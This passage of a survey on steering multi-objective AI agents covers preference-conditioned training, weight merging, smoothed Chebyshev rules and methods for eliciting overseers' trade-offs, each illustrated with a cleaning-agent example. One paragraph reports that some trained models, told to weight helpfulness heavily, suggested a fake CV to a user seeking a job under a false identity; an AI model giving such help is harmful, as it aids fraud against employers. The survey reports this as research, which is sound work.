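Setting $w$ to 0.7 gives a model whose parameters are weighted 70% towards the helpful specialist and 30% towards the harmless one. Its behaviour may not be a 70–30 compromise, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Merging also takes a lot of computation when every query comes with different weights, as Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*.

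The method MO-ODPO puts the weights in the prompt. During training, it draws weights for each prompt, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them in front of the prompt. The model produces two responses, and a separate reward model scores them on each objective. MO-ODPO then adds up each response's weighted scores and trains the model to make the response with the higher total more likely.

Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the totals are 0.78 and 0.56, so the model learns to prefer the first response. With the weights swapped, the totals are 0.42 and 0.74, so it learns to prefer the second. Because the preferred response depends on the weights, the model needs them as part of its input.

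Gupta and colleagues tested 11 settings on two tasks: answering requests helpfully and harmlessly, and writing summaries that are comprehensive and faithful to the source. The results were spread fairly evenly along a front that dominated those of Rewarded Soups and most other methods. Merging did better when the specialists had the same kind of training as MO-ODPO. It then reached the highest score on each objective separately, but still gave worse compromises in between. When another language model compared the responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than those of the competing methods.

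Gupta and colleagues write that the weights can guide outcomes but can't guarantee them, and one of their examples shows how poorly the weights predict a model's behavior. A user asks how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller, with the weights set to 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. MO-ODPO advises against it and lists the risks. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt suggests a fake CV. A third model suggests a CV with a false name and address, and warns about getting caught.

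Multi-Objective Control, the method of He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also puts the preference vector $\mathbf{p}$ in the prompt, but adds a penalty for not following it. In simplified form, training maximises

$$c_1\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{J} \;-\; c_2 \max\bigl(0,\; \text{MSE}(\bar{\mathbf{R}}, \mathbf{p}) - \phi\bigr)$$

The first part is the usual weighted sum of the training objectives $\mathbf{J}$. In the second part, $\bar{\mathbf{R}}$ is the vector of average rewards, MSE is its mean squared distance from the preference vector, and $\phi$ is the distance allowed without penalty. The computer adjusts $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training so that neither part is neglected. The penalty compares rewards directly with preference numbers, so the rewards must be on a suitable scale.

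He and colleagues measured how well the model followed requests with Kendall's tau, which checks, for every pair of settings, whether requesting more of an objective also produced relatively more of it. A value of 1 means every pair is in the right order. Multi-Objective Control scored 1.00 on both of its tasks (humour against helpfulness, and harmlessness against helpfulness). Rewarded Soups scored 1.00 and 0.96, and Rewards-in-Context, a prompt-based method, scored 0.78 and 0.91. With 11 settings there are 55 pairs, so 0.78 means about six pairs were in the wrong order.

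This is good evidence that the scores follow the right order, but it doesn't show how evenly they are spaced. A cleaning agent whose quiet score went 20, 21, 22, 89, 90 over five settings would get a perfect 1.00, even though nearly all the change happens in one step. Tau also differs little between the new method and merging. The two methods differed more in hypervolume, which, for two objectives, is the area of score combinations that at least one setting matches or beats. (Measured from (0, 0), the cleaning agent's A, B and C cover 4,100, and A and C alone cover 3,200.) For humour and helpfulness, Multi-Objective Control reached 14.2 and Rewarded Soups 6.1. So the new method offers better compromises, but merging already put its own in nearly the right order.

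The model's rewards also followed the requested preference vectors when those vectors were not in its training data. The new vectors lay between ones that were, so the experiment tested interpolation. All scores came from reward models, not people.

PARM gives the preference vector to a reward model instead of the language model. The reward model then guides the language model's choice of words as it writes. This could be useful when an overseer wants to steer a model that nobody can retrain. However, He and colleagues note that methods that intervene during generation, as PARM does, add delay, and that severe constraints can make the text worse.

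In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) tested how close merging comes to a model trained for exactly the requested trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained six models at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then asked for the five trade-offs halfway between them. For each request, they either used the nearest model or merged the two neighbours, and compared the scores with those of a model trained directly at that weight. The average gap was 1.69 for the nearest model and 1.14 for merging. With only three trained models, the gap for the nearest model was 2.40.

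Merging was closer on average but not always. At a weight of 0.9, it fell well short of the directly trained model's helpfulness. Picking the nearest model did worst at 0.1, partly because the model with the nearest weight often isn't the one with the nearest scores. Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training a model directly at the chosen weight when its exact behaviour matters. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

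### Which objectives need a dial?

A dial is useful only if the objectives conflict. If the same answers are both more correct and more helpful, an overseer gains nothing by trading one for the other, and Tsoi and Dönmez call such a dial a false choice. They looked for two signs of conflict that developers could easily check before training a steerable model.

One measure is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs in which the response that annotators or a model scored higher on one objective scored lower on the other. Another is the correlation between the two scores that a reward model gives the starting model's answers to a set of prompts. It shows whether answers that do well on one objective also do well on the other. Models were then trained at several weights to check whether both scores improved over the starting model's.

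| Helpfulness paired with | Source of the data's scores | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | People | −0.16 | 23% | Only 0.9 |
| Shorter answers | People | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | None |
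| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | None |

On the data scored by people, the signs predicted the results well. Correctness and coherence improved together with helpfulness at every weight, so one model can serve everyone. Brevity conflicted with helpfulness in 77% of pairs, and adjusting the weight produced a clean trade-off between them. The signs also predicted that the three pairs of objectives from the GPT-4 data would improve together, as correctness and helpfulness did, but every trained model did worse on the second objective than the starting model.

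The apparent conflict between honesty and helpfulness may come partly from how wordy and repetitive the trained models had become. On the GPT-4 data, they wrote up to about 970 words per answer, and over 95% of answers repeated some sequence of four words or word pieces. When Tsoi and Dönmez reran the same models with a setting that suppresses repetition, answers became 59% shorter on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, which fits the high correlations much better. On the other dataset, the same setting cut length by 49% but barely changed the scores.

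So a large part of the apparent conflict came from length and repetition. The experiment can't show how much, because the new setting also changed the wording and content, and the same reward model judged both versions. The reward model may give repetition lower scores, or the shorter answers may really be better. Either way, a developer who looked only at the first set of scores might have given overseers a dial between honesty and helpfulness on which every setting produced a long-winded model. Tsoi and Dönmez advise checking length and repetition before treating any two objectives as conflicting, and they leave it to the people affected to decide which trade-offs to expose.

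### Do neighbouring settings behave alike?

An overseer who turns a dial slightly will expect a slight change. With a weighted sum, the cleaning agent breaks this expectation, since moving the weight on work from 0.49 to 0.51 replaces C with A. A preference-conditioned policy trained on weighted sums can have the same jump. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smoothed Chebyshev rule:

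$$u(\mathbf{f}, \boldsymbol{\omega}) = -\tau \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\omega_k\,(I_k - f_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $f_k$ is the score on objective $k$, $I_k$ is an upper bound on the scores the agent can reach on that objective, $\omega_k$ is the preference weight, and $\tau$ controls the smoothing. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the rule approaches the ordinary Chebyshev rule, in which only the largest weighted shortfall counts.

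The cleaning agent shows why this helps. Suppose it may mix A and C, running A on a share $p$ of days. Its shortfalls from (90, 90) are then $70(1-p)$ for work and $70p$ for quiet. With a weight of $w$ on work, the larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two are equal:

$$w \cdot 70(1-p) = (1-w)\cdot 70p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = w$$

So a weight of 0.49 on work means running A on 49% of days, and 0.51 means 51%. Raising the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the average score for quiet by 1.4 points, whereas with the weighted sum it would fall by 70.

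Kubo and colleagues prove that, with the smoothed rule, each preference corresponds to exactly one point on the Pareto front, and that the point moves at a limited rate as the preference changes. The proof covers problems with a finite number of situations and actions, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. They don't extend it to neural networks, although their neural version had the best average rank for hypervolume among six methods on eight test tasks.

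In practice, a dial can still work poorly if the model was trained on the wrong mix of weights. Gupta and colleagues found that when training drew mostly extreme weights on the helpful-and-harmless task, the model could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summary task, drawing mostly balanced weights left the model stuck near one point of the front. They avoided both failures by choosing the distribution of weights to suit the task.

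Turning a dial can abruptly change what an agent does, even when its scores change smoothly. *Interpretability by Design for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* observes that the relation between scores and a policy's parameters is generally not unique, and proposes training with a locally linear map between the two. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, show what can go wrong without such a link. In their version of the submarine game, treasure lies on both sides of the starting point. Two policies can have nearly the same scores for treasure and time even though one always goes left and the other right. If the waters on the left were hostile, a user couldn't tell from the scores which policy would enter them.

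They propose a way to find such pairs. An engineer first trains a set of policies and records 50 runs of each. A second neural network, the encoder, compresses the situations and actions of each run into three numbers, placing similar runs close together. Averaging over the runs gives each policy a position in a "behaviour space". The engineer then goes along the front from one end to the other and, for each pair of neighbours, compares the distance between their behaviours with the distance between their scores:

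$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{d_{\text{behaviour}}(i,j)}{d_{\text{scores}}(i,j)}$$

Suppose the cleaning agent has two policies scoring (70, 40) and (71, 39). They are 1.4 apart in scores and 1.4 apart in behaviour, so the ratio of behaviour distance to score distance is 1. A third policy, scoring (61, 49), is 14 from the second in scores and 1.4 in behaviour, so that ratio is 0.1. The first pair stands out because a manager who saw only the scores would have no reason to look closer. Perhaps one policy vacuums for a few minutes every half hour and the other does all its vacuuming before lunch. A person watches recordings of both and decides whether the difference matters.

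Mone and colleagues also calculated two overall measures of whether policies with similar scores behave similarly, where 1 is perfect. The left–right game scored about 0.5 on both. A simulated hopping robot with 160 policies scored about 0.95, but some pairs of its policies still moved differently. Policy 50 lunged forward with large, abrupt movements, while policy 51 stayed more upright and moved smoothly, and several other pairs differed in the same way. For a simulated running robot with 80 policies, the pair they flagged looked almost the same to a human viewer, so flagged pairs don't always differ visibly.

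The method can't identify which differences are harmful or whether they reveal a missing objective. It also depends on the quality of the encoder, and ordering policies along the front gets harder with more than two objectives. Still, it can run on a laptop, and it helps people decide which recordings to watch first. For a preference-conditioned policy, an engineer would have to apply it to a sample of settings and would not be checking the behaviour between them. A cautious team could let the overseer choose only among settings whose recordings somebody has watched.

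## How can overseers be asked which trade-off they want?

Even when changing a weight has predictable effects, someone has to choose its value, and few office managers could say whether they want a weight of 0.6 or 0.7 on quiet. Elicitation is the procedure for finding out what a person prefers. Most procedures from MCDM are interactive, meaning the computer uses each response to help choose what to show next. The person may respond by accepting or rejecting a proposed trade, setting a target, picking from a short list or, more recently, writing a sentence in plain English.

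Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, argue that people find it hard to put a number on how much they like something, and that comparisons come more naturally and stay more consistent over time. Several well-known methods still require numbers, but these describe results, such as a desired score, and are easier to interpret than weights.

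### Trade-off questions and free search

The 1976 method of Zionts and Wallenius assumes that the decision maker's preferences are a weighted sum and uses their answers to narrow down the weights. Suppose the cleaning agent is running A, which scores (90, 20). The computer asks whether the manager would give up 40 points of work for 30 points of quiet, which is the move from A to B. The manager says yes. With a weight of $w$ on work, this means that the gain outweighs the loss:

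$$30(1-w) > 40w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w < \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

The computer picks a weight in this range and finds that the best policy is C, which beats both A and B at every weight below 0.43. The manager had agreed to move to B but got C instead. The computer then asks whether the manager would give up 40 points of quiet for 30 points of work, which is the move from C to B. The manager says yes again, which requires $w$ to be above 4/7, or about 0.57. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the method has to ignore one of the manager's answers, though both are sensible.

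Zionts and Wallenius designed their method for linear problems, whose fronts have no hollow like the one around B. The front for a trained agent may have one.

In free search, the person decides where to look next instead of answering fixed questions. They can easily change their mind, because they can return to anything they have seen and the computer rules nothing out based on earlier answers. The manager could look at A, B and C in any order and stop at B. However, the person gets little help deciding where to look or when to stop. On a front with thousands of points, they also need a way to tell the computer which part to show.

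### Naming a result instead of a weight

A reference point is a set of desired scores, one for each objective. In the reference-point method, which Andrzej Wierzbicki proposed in 1980, the person names these scores and the computer finds the option with the smallest worst shortfall. Miettinen and Ruiz (2016), in *NAUTILUS Framework*, give the rule for objectives that should be low. For scores that should be high, it becomes:

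$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_i \; \mu_i\,\bigl(q_i - V_i(\pi)\bigr)$$

Here $q_i$ is the desired score on objective $i$, and $\mu_i$ usually just puts the objectives on a common scale. A small extra term breaks ties, so the result is always Pareto-optimal. This method is the Chebyshev rule with the person's target in place of the ideal point.

Suppose the manager asks for (55, 55). Both scores already run from 0 to 100, so each $\mu_i$ can be 1. A negative shortfall means the policy does better than the target.

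| Policy | Shortfall on work | Shortfall on quiet | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −35 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 35 | −35 | 35 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The computer returns B. Given the same target, Q-steering would alternate between A and C and reach the target on average. If the manager finds B too loud and moves the target to (40, 80), the worst shortfalls become 60 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C, so the computer returns C. Setting the target too low also does no harm. If the target is (40, 40), which D matches exactly, the computer still returns B, which beats the target by 10 points on both scores.

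The manager still has to think of a sensible target. A request for (85, 85) would also return B, which falls 35 short on each score, and the manager would learn mainly that the request was unrealistic.

In NIMBUS, the person instead looks at one solution and classifies each objective by how it should change. Ceyhan lists five classes: improve it, improve it up to a stated level, keep it as it is, let it get worse, or let it change freely. The computer turns the classes into one or more optimisation problems and returns up to four new solutions. For example, a manager who has A might ask for more quiet and let work fall, but not below 45. B is the only other policy on the front that satisfies this. If the manager let work change freely, the computer could go as far as C.

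This is close to how people complain about an office ("it's too loud, and I don't mind if the bins wait"). It also requires the person to say explicitly which score may get worse.

### Starting from a poor solution

*E-NAUTILUS* (Ruiz, Sindhya and colleagues, 2015) lets a person search for a trade-off without giving anything up along the way. The person starts at a point that combines each objective's worst score on the front, partly to avoid anchoring, the pull of a starting value on later judgements. For the cleaning agent, this point is (20, 20), which takes its work score from C and its quiet score from A. The person then moves towards the front in steps that never lower a score.

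The computer finds the front beforehand. The person decides how many steps to take and how many options to see at each. The computer sorts the solutions that are still within reach into groups, picks a representative of each group, and shows a point part of the way towards it:

$$\mathbf{z}_{\text{new}} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbf{z}_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{V}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps left, including this one, and $\mathbf{V}$ contains the representative's scores. If the manager chooses four steps and three options, the first step covers a quarter of the distance from (20, 20) to each of A, B and C:

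| Option shown | Direction | Policies still within reach |
|---|---|---|
| (37.5, 20) | Towards A | A and B |
| (27.5, 27.5) | Towards B | B |
| (20, 37.5) | Towards C | B and C |

A manager can still reach a policy if it scores at least as well as the chosen point on every objective. Picking the middle option therefore commits the manager to B, even though three steps remain. A manager who heads towards A has ruled out C but can still end at B. For each option, the computer shows the best score still attainable on each objective, and the manager can step back.

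The intermediate points only indicate a direction, since there may be no policy that scores (27.5, 27.5). Only the last step offers solutions that actual policies achieve.

Other methods in the NAUTILUS family ask the person for a direction instead of a choice. Miettinen and Ruiz describe several ways to state one. The person can rank the objectives by how important it is to improve them, divide 100 points among them, or give ratios, such as two points of quiet for every point of work.

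Ruiz and colleagues designed E-NAUTILUS for engineering problems with slow simulations, so the computer does the slow computation before the person starts choosing. This suits steering, because an agent also learns its policies before deployment. But an overseer who wants a slightly quieter afternoon already has an agent running on the front. Going back to (20, 20) and working up to the front again is a lot of effort for a small adjustment, so the method seems better for the first choice than for later ones.

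### Learning from comparisons

The simplest question to ask an overseer is which of two options they prefer. The computer must then infer the trade-off from several answers, because each one reveals little and may be a mistake. Bayesian methods do this by assigning a probability to each possible preference and revising those probabilities after every answer.

Suppose the manager's weight on work is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal odds. The computer shows A and C. If the weight is 0.7, A is worth 69 and C is worth 41, a difference of 28. If it is 0.3, the difference is −28. A logistic rule turns the difference into the chance that the manager picks A:

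$$P(\text{A over C}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{u_A - u_C}{20}\right)}$$

The 20 controls how often people choose the worse option. The chance is 0.80 if the weight is 0.7, and 0.20 if it is 0.3. When the manager picks A, Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(w = 0.7 \mid \text{A over C}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.80}{0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.20} = 0.80$$

If the manager picks A over C again, the probability that the weight is 0.7 rises to 0.94. If they pick C the second time, it returns to 0.5. Comparing A with B would have been less informative. Picking A would have raised the probability only to 0.65, because B is worth 50 at either weight. The computer can therefore save the overseer time by choosing informative questions, but whether a question is worth interrupting a busy overseer for is a separate problem.

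No sequence of answers can lead this computer to B, because it can only use weighted sums. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid this restriction with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the utility of every possible combination of scores, and the uncertainty of each estimate, without assuming a particular formula. They do assume that a higher score is always better. They build this in by adding artificial comparisons in which every option beats the worst possible scores and loses to the best possible ones, so the person doesn't have to answer these obvious questions.

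An overseer can be asked pairwise, ranking or clustering questions. In a pairwise question, the person chooses between the winner of the last comparison and a new option. In a ranking question, they insert each new option into a growing list. In a clustering question, they pick the best option and sort the rest into groups. In a comparison with simulated users and five objectives, ranking generally gave the best results and pairwise questions the worst, especially when the answers were noisy.

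Zintgraf and colleagues collected 50 responses from online workers, who had one minute with each type of question to find a good job offer. The offers differed in salary, days of home working and length of probation, and the workers followed a written description of somebody's preferences. Unlike in the simulation, all three types of question led to similar utility, perhaps partly because people answered about 15 pairwise questions in a minute but only 8 to 10 of the others. The simulation gave every method the same number of questions.

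Ranking still got the most first-place votes as a tool for making decisions, and clustering was the least popular. Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also preferred ranking. They chose among 75 settings for traffic signals, scored on 11 objectives, and picked the same setting when they used ranking but different settings when they used pairwise comparison. Ranking might be more reliable, but the agreement could also be a coincidence, because nobody knew which setting each expert truly wanted.

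### What should people compare?

A table of scores leaves out a lot, and a recording of one run can mislead. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that comparing single runs can't reveal whether a person prefers a policy that is sometimes good and sometimes bad to one that is always mediocre. They propose showing each policy as a small set of example runs, each labelled with the percentage of the time it happens. For example, a drive to the airport might take 40 minutes 90% of the time and three hours the other 10%, when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour.

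For a problem with $k$ objectives, they prove that $k+1$ runs are enough to match the policy's average scores exactly. The office manager would therefore need at most three example days per policy. These runs only have to match the average, so they may not include a rare disaster. An engineer who wants the overseer to know about the one very loud hour should add it deliberately.

Their algorithm assumes that the person's preferences are a weighted sum. Among the policies that are each best on a single objective, it finds the one the person likes most, then uses comparisons to estimate how much other policies are worth relative to it. If the manager's answers showed that C was worth 0.594 times as much as A, the weight on work would have to be 0.7. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of objectives, which is encouraging for the ten-objective value system mentioned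 earlier. However, a manager who wants B would again get something else.

People can also give more information with each answer by comparing groups of behaviours. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges recordings of a robot in a circular chart, with similar behaviours next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches the recordings, moves any that don't belong, and marks the better group. The computer then draws pairs from the two groups and treats each pair as a preference.

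Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one for 21 minutes each to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group interface, and 10.8% of the group preferences were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pairwise ones. Robots trained with group preferences earned 60.9% more reward on average, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group interface more efficient and useful but harder to use, and some said it took more mental effort.

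The 86.7% figure needs some care, because comparing a group of eight with a group of five counts as eight preferences even though the user made one judgement. In a simulation that gave every method the same number of preferences, comparing computer-suggested groups worked worse than comparing pairs. Comparing groups chosen by a simulated user who explored the recordings worked slightly better than comparing pairs, but not significantly. So the benefit may come more from letting people choose what to compare than from the grouping.

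Kompatscher and colleagues used the preferences to train the robot, not to steer it after training. The same kind of chart could help an overseer browse a large set of stored policies, but Kompatscher's team recommends fewer than 200 recordings at a time.

### Soft and hard bounds

People can't directly rule something out by comparing options. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called Active-MoSH. For each objective, the person gives a soft bound, a score they would like to reach, and a hard bound, a limit no solution may cross.

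The main example is brachytherapy, a form of radiotherapy that places the radiation source inside the body, near the tumour. A clinician treating cervical cancer might want more than 95% of the tumour to get the full dose and refuse any plan below 90%. For the bladder, the clinician might prefer a dose under 513 centigrays and refuse anything over 601.

In each round, the person sees a few options and moves one bound. The computer treats the new value as a noisy estimate of the bound the person really wants. It also ranks the options by how close they are to that bound, assuming that the person is now most interested in the closest ones. It then uses this ranking to update the probabilities of different trade-offs with the Plackett–Luce model, which reduces to the logistic rule when there are only two options. Finally, it finds a large set of promising options and narrows it to a few that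 cover the remaining possibilities.

The assumption about closeness is a guess about what people mean. A manager who raises the minimum for quiet from 40 to 45 may want a policy just above 45, or may want much less noise.

A second component, C-MoSH, looks for good options just outside the bounds by checking whether relaxing one bound slightly would allow a much better score on another objective. With the earlier threshold of 45 for quiet and a policy at (90, 44), the manager would learn that lowering the threshold by one point gains 40 points of work. But if the bound protects somebody's safety, it is not obvious that the overseer should keep seeing how much they would gain by relaxing it.

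Chen and colleagues tested the full method with 21 online participants, who chose AI-generated pictures for a magazine cover. Each task described a balance between realism and vivid colour, and the participants tried to match it with four kinds of feedback. Afterwards they rated each kind from 1 to 5:

| | Active-MoSH with C-MoSH | Pairwise | Partial ranking | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
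| Mental effort | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Expressiveness | 4.25 | 3.20 | 3.58 | 2.58 |
| Trust | 4.50 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Seconds per answer | 9.7 | 2.8 | 16.7 | 11.5 |

Participants found the bounds more demanding but felt they could express their preferences better. The gain in expressiveness over partial ranking was not significant (p = 0.06, against the study's threshold of 0.05). After two rounds, they had also found better pictures with the bounds than with pairwise comparison or full ranking, but the advantage over partial ranking was again not significant.

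The evidence on confidence is weaker than the trust ratings suggest. Chen and colleagues measured confidence by dividing the round in which a good option first appeared by the number of rounds the person completed. Someone who sees a good picture in round 4 and stops after round 5 gets 0.8. Adding C-MoSH raised the average from 0.62 to 0.80. The full method had no significant advantage over the other kinds of feedback at first. It did after participants had used it four times in a row, but they didn't get that practice with the other kinds. Oddly, the measure also gives a lower score when a good option appears earlier, even if the person stops equally soon afterward. Someone who sees a good picture in round 1 and stops after round 2 gets only 0.5. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may also stop because they are tired.

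They also ran a case study with one expert and the records of three patients. The expert had 30 minutes to find a plan as good as the one the clinic had approved. The six objectives were the dose to the tumour and the doses to five healthy regions. The researchers divided each score by that of the approved plan and averaged the results, so a score of 1 matches the approved plan. Active-MoSH reached 1.11, full ranking 0.82, and partial ranking and pairwise comparison 0.80 each.

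For one patient, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour and gave the bladder 457.8 centigrays. With Active-MoSH, the expert found a plan that was better on both, with 96.0% coverage and 436.2 centigrays. With pairwise comparison, the expert struggled to beat 89.0% coverage and 556.3 centigrays, and that coverage would fail the 90% minimum in the example above.

These are large differences, and the task is much closer to real work than choosing magazine covers. But with only one expert, we can't tell how other clinicians would do. The summary score is also an average, so a lower dose to the bladder can offset a higher dose to the bowel, even if a clinician would not accept that exchange.

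### Asking in plain language

ParetoChat, which Ceyhan introduced in October 2026, lets people say what they want in ordinary sentences. A language model translates each request into a formula and its parameters, such as weights, a reference point or a strict order of priorities. Conventional optimisation software then finds a solution, and the language model explains the result and how it interpreted the request.

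In Ceyhan's example, a user weighs the cost of deliveries against the time they take. The user first asks for a balance and gets a plan that costs 9,000 euros and takes 36 minutes. The user then asks for about 30 minutes and gets a plan that costs 25,000 euros and takes 34 minutes. The user objects to the cost and asks for something in between, and ParetoChat finds a plan that costs 14,000 euros and takes 35 minutes. The user can save plans, go back to earlier ones and change direction at any time, so this is a free search in which ParetoChat interprets the user's requests.

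The interpreter can turn a request into the wrong weights. Ceyhan, who works for the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway.com, tried ParetoChat on the company's past data. In one session, with 449 orders and 284 couriers, the user asked for the smallest possible delivery delay. ParetoChat set the weight on delay to 0.8, which gave a total delay of 288 minutes. The user asked how low the delay could go and got the same weights and the same plan. When the user repeated the question, ParetoChat raised the weight to 0.9 and found a plan with a delay of 285 minutes. It gave delay strict priority only when the user asked for that by its technical name, lexicographic. Yet in a session with data from another city, it had chosen strict priority immediately for almost the same request.

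The user could spot the problem because ParetoChat displays the formula it chose. But someone who needs a plain-language interface may not know the difference between a weight of 0.9 and strict priority. In this session the mistake caused three minutes of delay. It would matter more if an overseer banned an action and the interpreter turned the ban into a large weight, which a big enough gain elsewhere could outweigh.

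### What a simulated decision maker can show

Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with NIMBUS and the reference-point method, using a language model in place of a person. The model can't see the formula for its value function, but it can look up the exact value of any solution it has received. It makes up to 15 requests, compares the values and keeps the best solution. Ceyhan ran each method 30 times on each type of problem.

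With ParetoChat, the user evaluated 5 to 7 solutions on average, compared with 10 to 21 with NIMBUS and 9 to 25 with the reference-point method, but the final choice was often slightly worse. For example, on a problem with three objectives and a non-linear value function, ParetoChat's final choice was 3.3% of the way from the best solution on the front to the worst, compared with 1.5% for NIMBUS and 0.7% for the reference-point method.

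Ceyhan uses the number of evaluated solutions as a proxy for cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. The number of requests was about the same for all three methods, so ParetoChat's lower count mostly reflects that it returns one solution per request, while the others can return several. The count also leaves out the effort of phrasing a request, reading the explanation and checking the formula.

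The ratings that Chen and colleagues collected show that effort is hard to measure indirectly. Their simulations counted a pairwise answer as one unit of effort and a moved bound as two, but moving a bound took more than three times as long as giving a pairwise answer. Time is a poor measure too, since participants spent longest on partial ranking but rated the bounds as more demanding. They also found full ranking easier than pairwise comparison, though it took four times as long.

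Simulated decision makers are still useful for testing whether a method can reach the best option when its user is consistent. Unlike people, they can have exactly the same preferences in every run, and the researcher knows the right answer. For instance, when Ceyhan told the simulated user to keep going for at least 15 rounds, ParetoChat found the best solution to a three-objective problem in 9 of 30 runs, compared with 1 without that instruction.

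Tests with simulated users are much less informative about how well a method will work for people. Ceyhan's simulated user was not subject to boredom and always had access to its exact utility for a solution. It also ran on the same language model as ParetoChat, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its requests may have been unusually easy for ParetoChat to interpret. Zintgraf and colleagues' ranking questions had a clear advantage with simulated users but no advantage in utility with real ones. Measuring effort requires experiments with people, such as a 164-participant comparison of three interactive methods.

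## Do people choose better by steering than by setting weights first?

Suppose the office manager sets weights of 0.7 for work and 0.3 for quiet and gets policy A, while a colleague in an identical office looks at all three policies on the front and picks B. Under the manager's weights, A scores 69 and B scores 50. These scores can't be used to judge who chose better, because A scores higher under those weights whatever the two people really wanted.

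A fair test needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on either method. Both groups also need the same objectives and options, since otherwise one group may do better only because it was given better ones. If the same people try both methods, half should start with steering and half with setting weights. Afsar, Miettinen and Ruiz (2021), in *Assessing the Performance of Interactive Multiobjective Optimization Methods*, point out that people learn about the problem as they go, so the order of the methods affects the results.

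It is hard to give both methods equal time, because fixed weights take one session while steering takes a few minutes many times over. Ten minutes every working day comes to about 40 hours a year. If the fixed-weights group gets an hour with a questionnaire, steering may win only because its group had 40 hours to think. Given the same 40 hours, an analyst setting fixed weights could interview the manager, try several rules in the office and correct the ones that went wrong.

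### How can anyone tell which choice was right?

The manager's preferences are private, so a researcher can't check whether a choice fits them. Zintgraf and colleagues got around this by assigning preferences to their online workers, who looked for a job offer to suit somebody else. The researcher then knows the right answer, but the experiment only tests how well people can convey a preference they already have. That leaves out much of the case for interactive methods, which is that people work out what they want along the way.

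Another way to judge people's choices is to ask whether they are satisfied. This is easy to do, but people often stop early. Afsar and colleagues note that real applications of interactive methods take surprisingly few rounds, perhaps because people find it stressful to give up one thing for another. Someone who stops to avoid that stress may still say they are satisfied.

Ishizaka and Siraj (2018), in *Are multi-criteria decision-making tools useful?*, tested three software tools using real rewards. At a British university, 145 people ranked five campus coffee shops, then each used one of the tools, which work out weights from people's judgements. With SMART, the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique, people rate each option and each criterion from 0 to 100, and the computer adds up the weighted ratings. With the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), they compare two things at a time on a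 scale from 1 to 9. With MACBETH, they describe each difference in words, from "very weak" to "extreme". After seeing the tool's ranking, people gave a final ranking.

A coin toss then decided whether each person's £10 voucher would be based on their first ranking or the tool's. The voucher was for the highest-ranked of three shops drawn at random, which gave people a reason to think about the lower places too. Anyone who by then preferred a different shop could offer up to £1 to swap. The computer drew a random fee, and the swap went ahead at that fee if it was no higher than the offer. People gain nothing by lying under this rule, because their offer decides whether they swap but not what they pay.

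| | SMART | AHP | MACBETH |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Average weight on a good location | 20.4% | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| Final ranking closer to the tool's ranking | 28 | 24 | 20 |
| Final ranking closer to the person's first ranking | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| Equally close to both | 10 | 13 | 12 |

Ishizaka and Siraj conclude that all three tools helped, but they counted most of the ties as successes. Without ties, the tools still lead by 72 to 38, but MACBETH's lead of 20 to 13 could easily be chance. The study also can't rule out that people simply deferred to the computer, since nobody reconsidered their ranking without seeing a tool's answer. Only 9 of the 93 people who could have asked for a swap did. The others may mostly have agreed with the ranking they were paid by, or they may not have minded getting their second-favourite campus café enough to ask.

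More troubling, MACBETH users gave location about twice the weight that the others did, though the groups were otherwise similar, so a stated weight depends partly on how the person was asked for it. The cafés' average scores did not differ significantly between tools, which suggests that the final choice depends less on the tool than the weights do. But each person used only one tool, so many could have ended up with a different café using another tool, even though the averages were similar.

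None of the three tools involves steering, so the experiment doesn't test whether steering is better. But its payment scheme would suit a comparison with steering. After a week with one policy, people could name a price for switching to the policy the other method had picked for them.

### Free search against stated weights

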